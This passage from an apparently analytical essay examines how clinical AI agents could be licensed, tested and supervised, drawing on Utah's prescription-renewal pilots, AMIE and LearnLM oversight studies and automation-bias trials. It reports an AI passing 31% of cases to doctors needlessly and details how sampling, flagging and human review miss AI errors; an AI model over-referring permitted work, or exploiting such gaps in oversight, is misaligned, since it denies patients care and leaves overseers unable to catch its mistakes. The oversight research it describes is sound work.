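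Bihorac objects that a doctor's licence binds a person who can be asked to explain a choice, while an AI system's licence binds a company that does not make the choice itself. This is right about single decisions but understates the value of audits. A medical board rarely learns that a doctor has spent ten years renewing a drug slightly too readily. If somebody checked the records of every conversation with an AI system, they could find such a pattern in a month.

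### The task as the thing that is licensed

In June 2026 the American Medical Association's House of Delegates called for laws under which AI tools work "at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). In the same resolution, the delegates told the AMA to study licensing for autonomous AI. On 13 October the AMA published a governance framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Its principle is that agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to a headline in Becker's Hospital Review (2026).

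Bihorac points out that a footnote in the framework defines "licensure" narrowly, as authorisation for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity, not a licence to practise medicine. In November the AMA set out this limit as policy in an announcement headed "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". In its press release, the AMA distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine, and asks people not to call AI a doctor.

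Under the October framework, an agent might get authority only to renew blood pressure drugs for stable adults. Utah has tried something similar in a pilot covering renewals of nearly 200 drugs (Penn LDI, 2026). A defined function is easier to test than general competence, and a regulator could withdraw one function without affecting the others. This is close to the product approach, since the FDA also cleared UpDoc for a defined use. The main difference is that under the AMA's principle, the agent keeps its authority only while it continues to perform well.

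The weak point of licensing by task is that the agent must recognise when a case falls outside the task. Mrs Duarte did not know that swollen lips were a reason to stop lisinopril, so she mentioned them in passing during a routine renewal. To notice that her case was no longer routine, an agent licensed only for renewals would need some general medical knowledge, just as Tom needed to know what coughing at lunch could mean. A test for such a licence would therefore have to include patients who mention things that take their case outside the task.

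The task licence does not settle who would have to explain the renewal either. If the AMA's June position applied, the treating doctor would have directed the agent, and a medical board could ask her why she trusted it with this patient. If nobody directed it, a regulator would again have to question the company.

### Licensing the people who build AI

Chinmayi Sharma, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. To get one, they would complete standardised training and prove their competence. They would then have to follow the profession's own technical and ethical standards, and tribunals could discipline them for malpractice.

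Sharma's main example comes from the start of the pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools within months to help diagnose Covid-19 or predict its spread. Some went from design to use in four weeks. Later reviews found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for patients. Under Sharma's scheme those errors would be malpractice, which would give an engineer a reason to refuse if a manager told her to ship the tool anyway. Other scholars had suggested only that courts hold software engineers to a professional standard when someone sues. One of them, Bryan Choi, doubted that AI engineering had enough agreed standards even for that. Sharma answers that fields come to agree on standards by becoming professions.

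This proposal best preserves the link between the licence and a person who has something to lose. The state can examine an engineer, and she can explain why she chose certain training data or skipped a test. But she could not explain what happened to Mrs Duarte. Sharma herself writes that once an AI system is built, even its developers cannot say exactly how it makes decisions. It is also unclear which engineer should be held responsible, since the base model, its medical tuning and the clinic's instructions may come from three companies.

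An engineer's licence would work better for failures that affect a whole product, such as releasing an agent that nobody had tested on patients with side effects. It could be combined with a licence for the system or the company, just as civil engineers hold licences and the state also inspects bridges. Sharma acknowledges the usual danger that a profession will use its entry rules to keep competitors out, and recommends safeguards.

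### Why the proposals copy clinicians and not aides

Most of these schemes take licensed clinicians as their model. Bressman and colleagues and the Cicero Institute both use nurse practitioners and physician assistants as precedents, and Bergman's supervised period resembles a doctor's residency. In each scheme the system or company gets some authority of its own. The AMA's June resolution was closer to the position of nursing aides, who have hardly any authority of their own and work under a nurse's.

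Under a scheme modelled on aides, an agent would have to pass a test, and a public registry would list the version that passed, along with any proven failures. Passing would only make the agent eligible to receive tasks. A named clinician would decide that Mrs Duarte was stable enough for the agent to handle her renewals, and the agent would have to contact that clinician when the swelling came up. If it didn't, a licensing board could ask the clinician why she had chosen this patient and how she was checking the agent's work. She could not explain the agent's error any better than the engineer could, but she would have assessed Mrs Duarte's health, and the board could discipline her for a poor assessment.

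The proposals already include parts of this. Cicero's L2 requires a licensed human who can intervene, and Bressman and colleagues would have the licence specify supervision for each function. Unlike the nursing guidelines, neither requires a judgement about each patient beforehand.

Bergman wants to go beyond delegation because the number of clinicians limits how much AI can add by helping them. Such help is useful, he told Penn LDI, but seeing more patients may wear clinicians out. The United States is expected to be short of tens of thousands of doctors, and he thinks only agents that work with little or no supervision can fill a gap of that size. Delegation also can't help a rural centre that has lost all its doctors, since nobody is left to delegate. Emanuel told Southwick (2026) in August that autonomous clinical AI is coming, and discussed a paper that projects it will be ready for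 some medical tasks by 2030.

Home health care, where a nurse checks periodically on aides who work alone, offers a partial answer. A doctor in another town could delegate Mrs Duarte's renewals to the agent and take its calls. How much this would help depends on how many patients one doctor can look after in this way. If each doctor could take on only a few hundred more, much of the shortage would remain. If each took on tens of thousands, doctors would know almost nothing about the patients they were answerable for, and their licences would protect those patients little better than the company's would.

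## Testing an AI agent and widening its authority in stages

A doctor in another town should know how well the agent handles Mrs Duarte's renewals before taking them on. Since January 2026, Utah has been trying to find that out with real patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a *regulatory sandbox*, which gives a company a temporary, monitored exemption from a rule so that it can test a new service. The office's first agreement on prescriptions is with Doctronic, which offers a free AI health assistant and paid video visits with doctors.

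### What Utah waived for Doctronic

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although its title calls it a draft. Utah normally prohibits authorising a prescription without a licence. The state's licensing division promised that for twelve months it would not act against Doctronic for letting its AI renew prescriptions, and it relaxed some telehealth rules.

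Under the waiver, the division also will not discipline a clinician who relies on the AI and does nothing except appear as the named prescriber. A lawyer who lent her name to a paralegal's business in this way would break her profession's conduct rules. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells the public that the licensing standards for the professionals behind each pilot are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to discipline. Patients can still sue, because the waiver covers only the state's own enforcement. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

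The AI may renew a prescription written by a clinician, for 30, 60 or 90 days, if the drug is on a list of about 190. The list includes statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood pressure drugs such as Mrs Duarte's lisinopril. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

Utah could waive only its own rules. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Bressman argues that Doctronic's service meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Utah holds that prescribing is part of practicing medicine, which states regulate. As a result, software that can renew a blood thinner reached patients without the review that UpDoc's insulin app went through.

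### One renewal, step by step

Suppose Mrs Duarte lives in Utah and is running out of lisinopril. She opens an account and proves her identity through an outside service. She photographs her pill bottle, and the software checks that the name matches hers and reads the drug and dose. It queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.

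Next the AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, allergies, new illnesses or recent tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

The agreement requires a hand-off to a doctor when the case is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient may be having a complication. It gives no values for the complexity thresholds. A patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can send any renewal back to a doctor. Mrs Duarte's swollen lips should trigger a hand-off, but only if she mentions them when the AI asks about side effects.

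### Three phases

Doctronic's authority grows in three steps:

1. A Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The signed agreement set this phase at the first 250 patients.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and doctors review every one afterwards.
3. Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses handed-off cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

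The state has since changed the first trigger so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must approve each move. That is an improvement, since 250 clean renewals of blood pressure drugs would provide little evidence about antidepressants. But a group can still be broad. The agreement's drug list puts about 40 medicines under "cardiovascular", and if the groups follow those headings, doctors might see only a handful of renewals for some of those drugs.

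Doctronic must report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of those a doctor reviewed, and the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the AI and the doctor reached the same decision. It must also send a random sample of conversations with patients' identities removed, and report complaints and any harm it learns of.

For each phase, the agreement requires Doctronic to measure certain things, such as the agreement rate and, later, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. In April, Bressman criticized this kind of arrangement, complaining that companies "define their own benchmarks" and persuade regulators to accept them. The office replies that companies may only propose benchmarks, which it and the licensing division must approve after hearing from clinicians. That answers the charge that nobody checks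 the benchmarks, but a reader of the agreement still cannot tell what result would stop the pilot from advancing.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board, eight doctors and three physician assistants, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the system went live. More fundamentally, it objected to treating renewals as clerical. It wrote that each renewal is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for years. In the terms of the nursing guidelines, the board thinks a renewal requires judgement that a professional must not delegate.

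The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that a doctor was approving every renewal in phase one, so patients were already getting the usual standard of care. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory. The department invited the board to examine the pilot's data, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

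This is a convincing defence of phase one, but the board was worried about what comes after it. The American College of Physicians made the point more precisely in its own letter, which acknowledged that doctors were reviewing the renewals for now but objected to the stated goal of eventually letting them go out without a doctor's approval. The letter also said that agreement rates do not, "standing alone", establish that the tool is safe to work independently.

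Critics also pointed out that the AI does not see a patient's full medical record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, the office conceded much of this. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not a poor kidney test result, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. The office replied that many renewals by humans rely on no more information than that. A Utah pharmacist may give a 30-day emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, and clinics often approve refill requests in batches. But it admitted that this was not a complete defence, because the missing information matters most in long-term treatment.

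As a compromise, the office recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, while letting patients decline both. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement would have excluded many of them.

### Results so far

The pilot was still in phase one in mid-2026. Its twelve-month term ran until October, and the office can extend a pilot by a year, up to twice. About three months after launch, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, though the office thought these weaknesses were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not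 yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

In May the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They thought the AI was right to hand over 69% of the cases it passed on and too cautious with the other 31%. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

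Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one doctor was satisfied with 97% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed a case only when the first asked for more information. The 97% figure is generous, because a second doctor would probably also have queried some of the 91% that the first approved. The other 3% is more informative. In those cases both doctors wanted more information before renewing, and in phase two such renewals would go to the pharmacy before any doctor had reviewed them. At the same rate, that would be about 30 in every 1,000 renewals.

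Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small and that the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own, though the state has started an independent review. Utah officials told the medical board in their *Healthcare AI* slides that the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If that holds up, some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

### The Legion and Nolla pilots

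In spring 2026, Utah let Legion Health's AI renew a limited set of psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand the case over at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

The pilot from Nolla Health goes further, because its AI diagnoses mild acne and writes the first prescription. Bruce (2026) reported in October, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the service starts at $4.99 a month. The AI may prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, and only to adults. It must block or hand over anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding or has severe acne. The office calls these conditions "hard stops".

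| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | Every renewal, until 250 in a medication group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two independent doctors |
| Mark for moving on | None in the agreement | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop, over hundreds of cases |
| Review after sending | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
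| Long-term review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

Nolla's agreement has the lowest agreement threshold but is probably still the best designed. Its two reviewers are independent, and it counts missed hard stops separately from ordinary differences of opinion. After a severe injury, a data breach or a critical failure, the company must also tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors check every prescription.

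Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor whom TechTarget quotes on "scope creep", worries that a vendor whose tool has won acceptance may be able to expand it with less scrutiny than it first faced. The order in which Utah signed these agreements supports her worry. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) in January that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. Nine months later another company was writing new prescriptions, and the office had by then asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 more proposals.

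### What 250 clean cases show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors. The system may still make them. If the true error rate is *p*, each renewal has a chance of 1 − *p* of being correct, and the chance that all 250 are correct is (1 − *p*)^250. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012.

A system that gets 1.2% of renewals wrong would still get 250 in a row right one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1.2% the 95% upper bound, meaning the highest error rate that is still reasonably plausible after a run with no errors. The real rate may be far lower. Dividing three by the number of cases gives almost the same answer.

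| Cases reviewed, no errors found | The true error rate could still be | Chance that the sample includes a problem affecting 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost certain |

Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients might use the system in its first year. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 mistakes in 20,000 renewals.

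The calculation assumes that later patients will resemble the first 250, and they may not. People who volunteer early for an AI service are probably more comfortable with technology and perhaps better at describing their symptoms. The office's May memo lists unknown self-selection among users as a reason nobody can yet judge the system's safety with confidence.

The total number of cases can also mislead, because most of them contain nothing dangerous. Suppose Nolla's doctors review 300 acne patients, six of whom are pregnant, and the AI correctly stops all six. The AI has missed no hard stops in 300 cases, but only six of those cases tested this one. It could still miss up to 39% of pregnant patients. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 pregnant patients. Similarly, 250 lisinopril renewals without an error are almost no evidence of how the AI would handle Mrs Duarte if none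 of those patients had swollen lips.

Collecting enough real cases would take years, so it makes sense to invent some. Testers can write 300 conversations in which the patient has swollen lips, sometimes mentioned only in passing, and count how often the AI renews the drug. In Utah's newer pilots, outside auditors are supposed to stress-test the guardrails, but their tests can cover only dangers that someone has thought of.

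### Why an agreement rate is not a safety rate

An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, however serious. Legion's mark of "over 98%" allows up to four disagreements in the first 250 cases, and all four could be about whether a lab test was recent enough. But on the rate alone, Legion would also pass, with 99.6% agreement, if the only disagreement were over a suicidal patient whose medicine the AI renewed without alerting anyone. Because of chance, the true disagreement rate after four disagreements in 250 cases could also be as high as 3.6%, well above Legion's 2% limit.

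The agreement rate also depends on what the doctor sees. In Utah the reviewing doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asks Mrs Duarte about swelling, the doctor reads a summary that doesn't mention it and approves. Both are wrong, but their agreement raises the rate. Reviewers may also start approving out of habit, and a company can raise its rate by having the AI hand over every slightly unusual case. Anyone reading an agreement rate therefore needs to know how many cases the AI handed over.

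Some harms appear too late for the review to catch. A doctor can compare her decision with the AI's on the day of the renewal, but a patient taking the blood thinner apixaban may bleed six weeks later. The diuretic chlorthalidone can disturb the balance of salts in the blood, and long-term use of the steroid prednisone can weaken bones. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised risks of this kind from their knowledge of the drugs.

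After consulting clinical experts, the office proposed new safeguards in its May memo. The AI would ask about bruising, blood in the urine and other signs of bleeding before each renewal of apixaban or two similar drugs, and any "yes" would go to a doctor. Patients on chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The state also took flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, off the list. The agreement rates had not revealed these problems. The memo also claimed that the list already excluded drugs needing routine lab monitoring, which looks doubtful because the memo went on to require lab tests for several drugs on the list.

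To calculate a safety rate, Utah would need to know how many patients came to harm. Under the Doctronic agreement, the company has to report only the harm "of which Participant becomes aware", and a patient with internal bleeding goes to an emergency department that has no reason to tell Doctronic. Utah would have to follow up every patient for perhaps three months after each renewal. It would also need a comparison group who renewed in the usual way, because some people on blood thinners bleed no matter who approves the prescription. Others come to harm because they couldn't get a renewal and stopped taking their medicine. Utah's officials cite an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year after not taking medicines as prescribed, so an AI that makes a few more errors than a doctor but reaches many more patients might still save lives. The pilot cannot show whether it would until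 it measures benefits as well.

### Exams and trials before sale

An exam is cheaper than supervised practice, and examiners can repeat it for every new version of the software. But a high score is weak evidence of how a model will treat patients. Bressman lists faults that it can hide, such as inventing facts, agreeing too readily with the patient or giving different answers to the same question. The main advantage of supervised practice, as in Utah, is that the AI also has to get the facts from patients, who may have forgotten which tablets they take.

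Aides get much less supervised practice before they work alone, and nobody reviews their first 250 baths. This is tolerable partly because an aide's mistakes affect one resident at a time.

Doctronic's application included evidence from before the pilot. The company had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. An agreement rate depends heavily on what researchers compare, because two people can disagree about the cause of a sore throat and both recommend rest and fluids. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors, and urgent care is a different job from renewing long-term medicines.

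The device trial of LumineticsCore, the eye-disease system, was stricter than Utah's pilot. The researchers set accuracy targets in advance and checked the system against specialists' grading of more detailed images, rather than against a doctor who had seen only the same photographs. About 200 of the patients had the disease, enough to estimate how often the system missed it. Utah's pilot has no independent measure of whether a renewal was right, and it may include very few patients for whom renewal would have been dangerous.

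But most devices, including UpDoc, never go through such a trial. Doctronic's renewals, with a doctor checking each one first, have therefore had a harder test in one respect than an insulin calculator. They also need a harder test, because an open conversation is much more difficult to test exhaustively than a fixed calculation.

Device law handles updates better than Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which has nothing like UpDoc's change control plan. Doctronic's doctor co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that doctors have found it overly cautious. That may well be right for patients, but the agreement does not restart the count of reviewed cases when the software changes. If Doctronic tunes the AI after 200 reviewed cases, doctors will check only 50 cases from the new version before it starts sending prescriptions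 by itself. Even if they find no errors in those 50, the true error rate could plausibly be nearly 6%.

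## Supervising an AI agent

After an agent has passed its tests, somebody still has to watch its work. A nurse supervises Rosa by walking past open doors and asking residents how they are. Ms Ortiz supervises Ben by reading his drafts. Both arrangements depend on a person producing work at roughly the speed another person can check it, a condition nobody had to write into the rules. An AI agent works much faster, and copies of it can work in fifty clinics at once.

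### How much one person can check

Suppose Dr Hale, the doctor in another town who takes on Mrs Duarte's renewals, oversees an agent that decides 2,000 renewals a day across many clinics. She needs two minutes to check one properly, and she can organise the checking in four ways.

| Method | What it needs from Dr Hale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each decision before it takes effect | Time for every case, and the power to refuse | The agent can work only as fast as she does |
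| Review every decision afterwards | The same time, and a way to undo a decision | The patient may already have taken the drug |
| Review a random sample | Enough cases for errors to show up, and a plan for when they do | She never sees most of the errors |
| Review only flagged cases | Good reason to trust the rule or program that does the flagging | She never sees the errors that the flags miss |

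Utah's Doctronic pilot is due to go through the first three in that order.

Checking all 2,000 renewals would take Dr Hale 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours, whether she does it before or after the decisions take effect. That is a day's work for more than eight doctors. If she had to approve them all herself in one eight-hour day, she would have about 14 seconds for each.

A 5% sample is manageable, since 100 renewals take about 3.3 hours. Suppose that 0.5% of the agent's decisions are wrong, which means ten patients a day. The chance that her sample contains at least one of those errors is

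1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 0.39.

On about six days in ten, she would find no errors, even though ten patients had received a wrong decision that day. Over time, 19 of every 20 errors would go undetected. These figures assume that she recognises every error she reviews. If she notices only half of them, she would find at least one error on 22% of days.

Sampling is better at showing whether the agent is getting worse. Say an update doubles the error rate to 1%. After a week, her samples would contain about seven errors instead of three or four, which could be chance. After a month, they would contain about 30 instead of 15, which is hard to attribute to chance, but by then the update would have harmed or endangered about 300 more patients.

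Flags can help Dr Hale find many more errors in the same time. If a second program flags 100 cases a day, including eight of the ten errors, she sees eight errors a day instead of one every two days. But she has to know that the program does catch eight. The 1,900 renewals it didn't flag contain the other two errors, and if she also read 50 of those each day, she would find an error about once in 20 days. It would take her months to find out that the flagging had deteriorated.

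Flags don't always help the person who reads them, either. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians checked AI-written medical summaries for omissions, sometimes with software that flagged sentences the summary had left out. They took about 11 minutes per summary with or without the flags, and their edits removed about the same share of omissions. The trial was tiny, but it suggests that two minutes may be optimistic for reviewing anything longer than a renewal. At 11 minutes each, 2,000 reviews would take more than 360 hours.

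### Doctors overseeing AMIE

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that questions patients and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a version that a doctor could oversee after the conversation. It was allowed to take a patient's history but not to give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that person. A second program screened each reply and could rewrite it up to three times before the patient saw it.

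After the conversation, AMIE wrote a case note and drafted a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A doctor read both alongside the transcript, edited them, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The doctor therefore approved the decision before it took effect, but could do so at any time and without sitting through the conversation.

The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times in text chats: once with AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a primary care doctor who had recently started independent practice. Like AMIE, the clinicians were barred from giving individual advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then oversaw the cases without knowing who had held each conversation. Independent doctors rated the results, and software compared the diagnoses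 with the correct answers.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the ban on individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| First diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Overseer sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overseer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93% | 83% | 80% |

AMIE kept to its limits about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. (Where advice begins was as hard to settle here as in law. On conversations from an earlier study, three raters agreed about 80% of the time.)

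As the last row of the table shows, the overseers' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The overseers did consistently correct details that AMIE had invented, and their edits improved the follow-up plans. But the raters thought that in 43% of AMIE's cases the overseer had not edited the patient's message appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues had given the overseers only general instructions, and the overseers and raters may have wanted different things from a note, so trained overseers might do better.

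Overseeing AMIE took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor who now sees 30 patients a day could oversee 50. That would help, but it would not go far towards filling a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors. The overseers also found the work tiring, probably in part because AMIE's notes were long.

The human groups were doing an unfamiliar job, by text and with actors, so their scores are a poor guide to how they practise. Google also funded the study and employed its authors.

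*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a different version of AMIE, which could suggest possible diagnoses, with real patients. Between April and November 2025, AMIE interviewed 100 people before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every chat live on a shared screen and could stop it for any of four reasons, including a risk of harm. No doctor had to stop a chat, but on three occasions the doctor added something, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

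This is the strictest supervision anyone has reported for such a system, but it saved no labour because each chat occupied one doctor from start to finish. The 100 chats without a stop also do not prove much, since the true rate of stops could plausibly still be 3%.

The clinician was supposed to read the transcript or a summary of the patient's conversation with AMIE before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to. A law that treated the appointment as the human check on AMIE's work would have counted those visits too.

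### Tutors approving an AI tutor's messages

Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi tested the strictest method in the table, human approval of every message, in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports the trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. It randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, an AI model tuned for teaching, under a human tutor's supervision.

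The 17 supervisors, all qualified teachers, read each message that LearnLM drafted and edited it where needed until they would have been happy to send it themselves. They approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts without edits.

Most of the edits had little to do with errors. About 44% changed the pace, typically because a pupil was losing patience with LearnLM repeatedly asking him to explain an answer he had already got right. A third made a message clearer, and a fifth adjusted the tone. One tutor wanted to greet a girl she had already helped twice, but LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions. These edits were judgements about an individual child and the child's mood, like those Lena makes all day at her table of five.

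Afterwards the tutors reviewed the edited messages and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. In one message, LearnLM had misquoted a pupil's answer about the highest common factor of 6 and 9. The reported error rate was 0.1% of all drafts, but the tutors looked for errors only in drafts that had been edited, so the count would not include errors in drafts that a tutor approved unchanged.

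Pupils tutored by LearnLM under supervision got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those with hints. The gap between the two kinds of tutoring was 5.5 points, with a plausible range of −1.4 to +12.4, so the supervised system was probably at least as good as the human tutors. The trial did not test LearnLM without a supervisor, so the supervisors' contribution is unknown.

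A small simulation that the LearnLM team ran after the trial, with some tutors playing the pupils, shows how expensive this checking is. A tutor working alone could handle 2.3 chats at once, compared with 3.5 for a tutor supervising LearnLM. But supervised chats lasted longer, so tutors completed only about 16% more of them per hour. The estimated cost of a session fell from £1.00 to £0.86, nearly all of which paid for the supervisor, with less than half a penny going to the AI.

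A second trial began in spring 2026. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the trial has 1,525 pupils in ten schools and runs for 12 weeks, and a human tutor again reviews every message. The plan, set out in Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), is to measure learning with an independent maths test, a harder standard than how pupils answer the next question on the same platform. Eedi planned to share the results in summer 2026. Like the first trial, this one has no group that uses the AI tutor unsupervised.

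Other researchers have tested AI tutors without a supervisor. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors planned and taught lessons for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, and their students gained as much as those with human tutors on live video. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI maths tutoring was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), one tool struggled to give good feedback. GRE candidates are usually motivated adults, so the *StudentBench* result may not carry over to a bored 13-year-old, the sort of pupil for whom the UK tutors kept stepping in.

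### How often reviewers miss the errors

All four methods rely on the reviewer recognising wrong decisions, which can be tested by planting errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

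The doctors whose AI advice contained errors scored 73%, while those who got error-free advice scored 85%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Doctors given flawed advice listed the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% of cases for the others. All 44 doctors had just completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

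This is strong evidence that a short course does not cure automation bias. It doesn't show that the doctors did worse than they would have without AI, because the comparison group was given correct AI answers. Real systems are also wrong much less than half the time, though that may make reviewers less alert.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how 46 doctors working in dermatology reviewed answers from an AI system that cited its sources. Each doctor answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 of their own errors but abandoned 23 answers that had been right.

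In cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, she kept her own answer 23 times out of 25 when she thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when a source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, but they matter for American device law, which exempts some software on condition that a professional can review the basis for its recommendations, because being able to review the basis can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

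Specialists reading images seem to resist AI errors better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists switched from a right judgement to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial on lung samples in which such switches occurred in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so reviewers adopted its error about one time in ten when it made one, which is the more important rate for a supervisor.

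An older experiment gave much worse results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which taught the readers to trust the system. Very experienced readers got 82% of the mammograms right when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

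These experiments use written cases or simulated tools, and doctors may behave differently with their own patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who received the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the AI, but the result would be the same if they had hardly used the reports.

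Even an alert reviewer helps only if she can see what the AI got wrong. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), three intensive care doctors and an AI agent predicted whether patients would die within 90 days, and the doctors had every record the agent could consult. The agent was wrong in 33 of the 72 cases, a share deliberately made higher than usual. In 20 of those 33, at least two doctors were wrong as well, and in 10 all three were. Some patients' outcomes are hard to predict. On average, one of these doctors working alone would have got at least half of the 33 wrong too.

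The converse problem arises when the AI is better than the person checking it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. The most recent, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), involved 70 clinicians. A less capable supervisor will sometimes overrule a correct decision, as the overseers did with AMIE's diagnoses.

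### What a supervisor knows about a person

Nurses and lawyers don't check everything either. They get by on a few sources of information that an agent may not provide.

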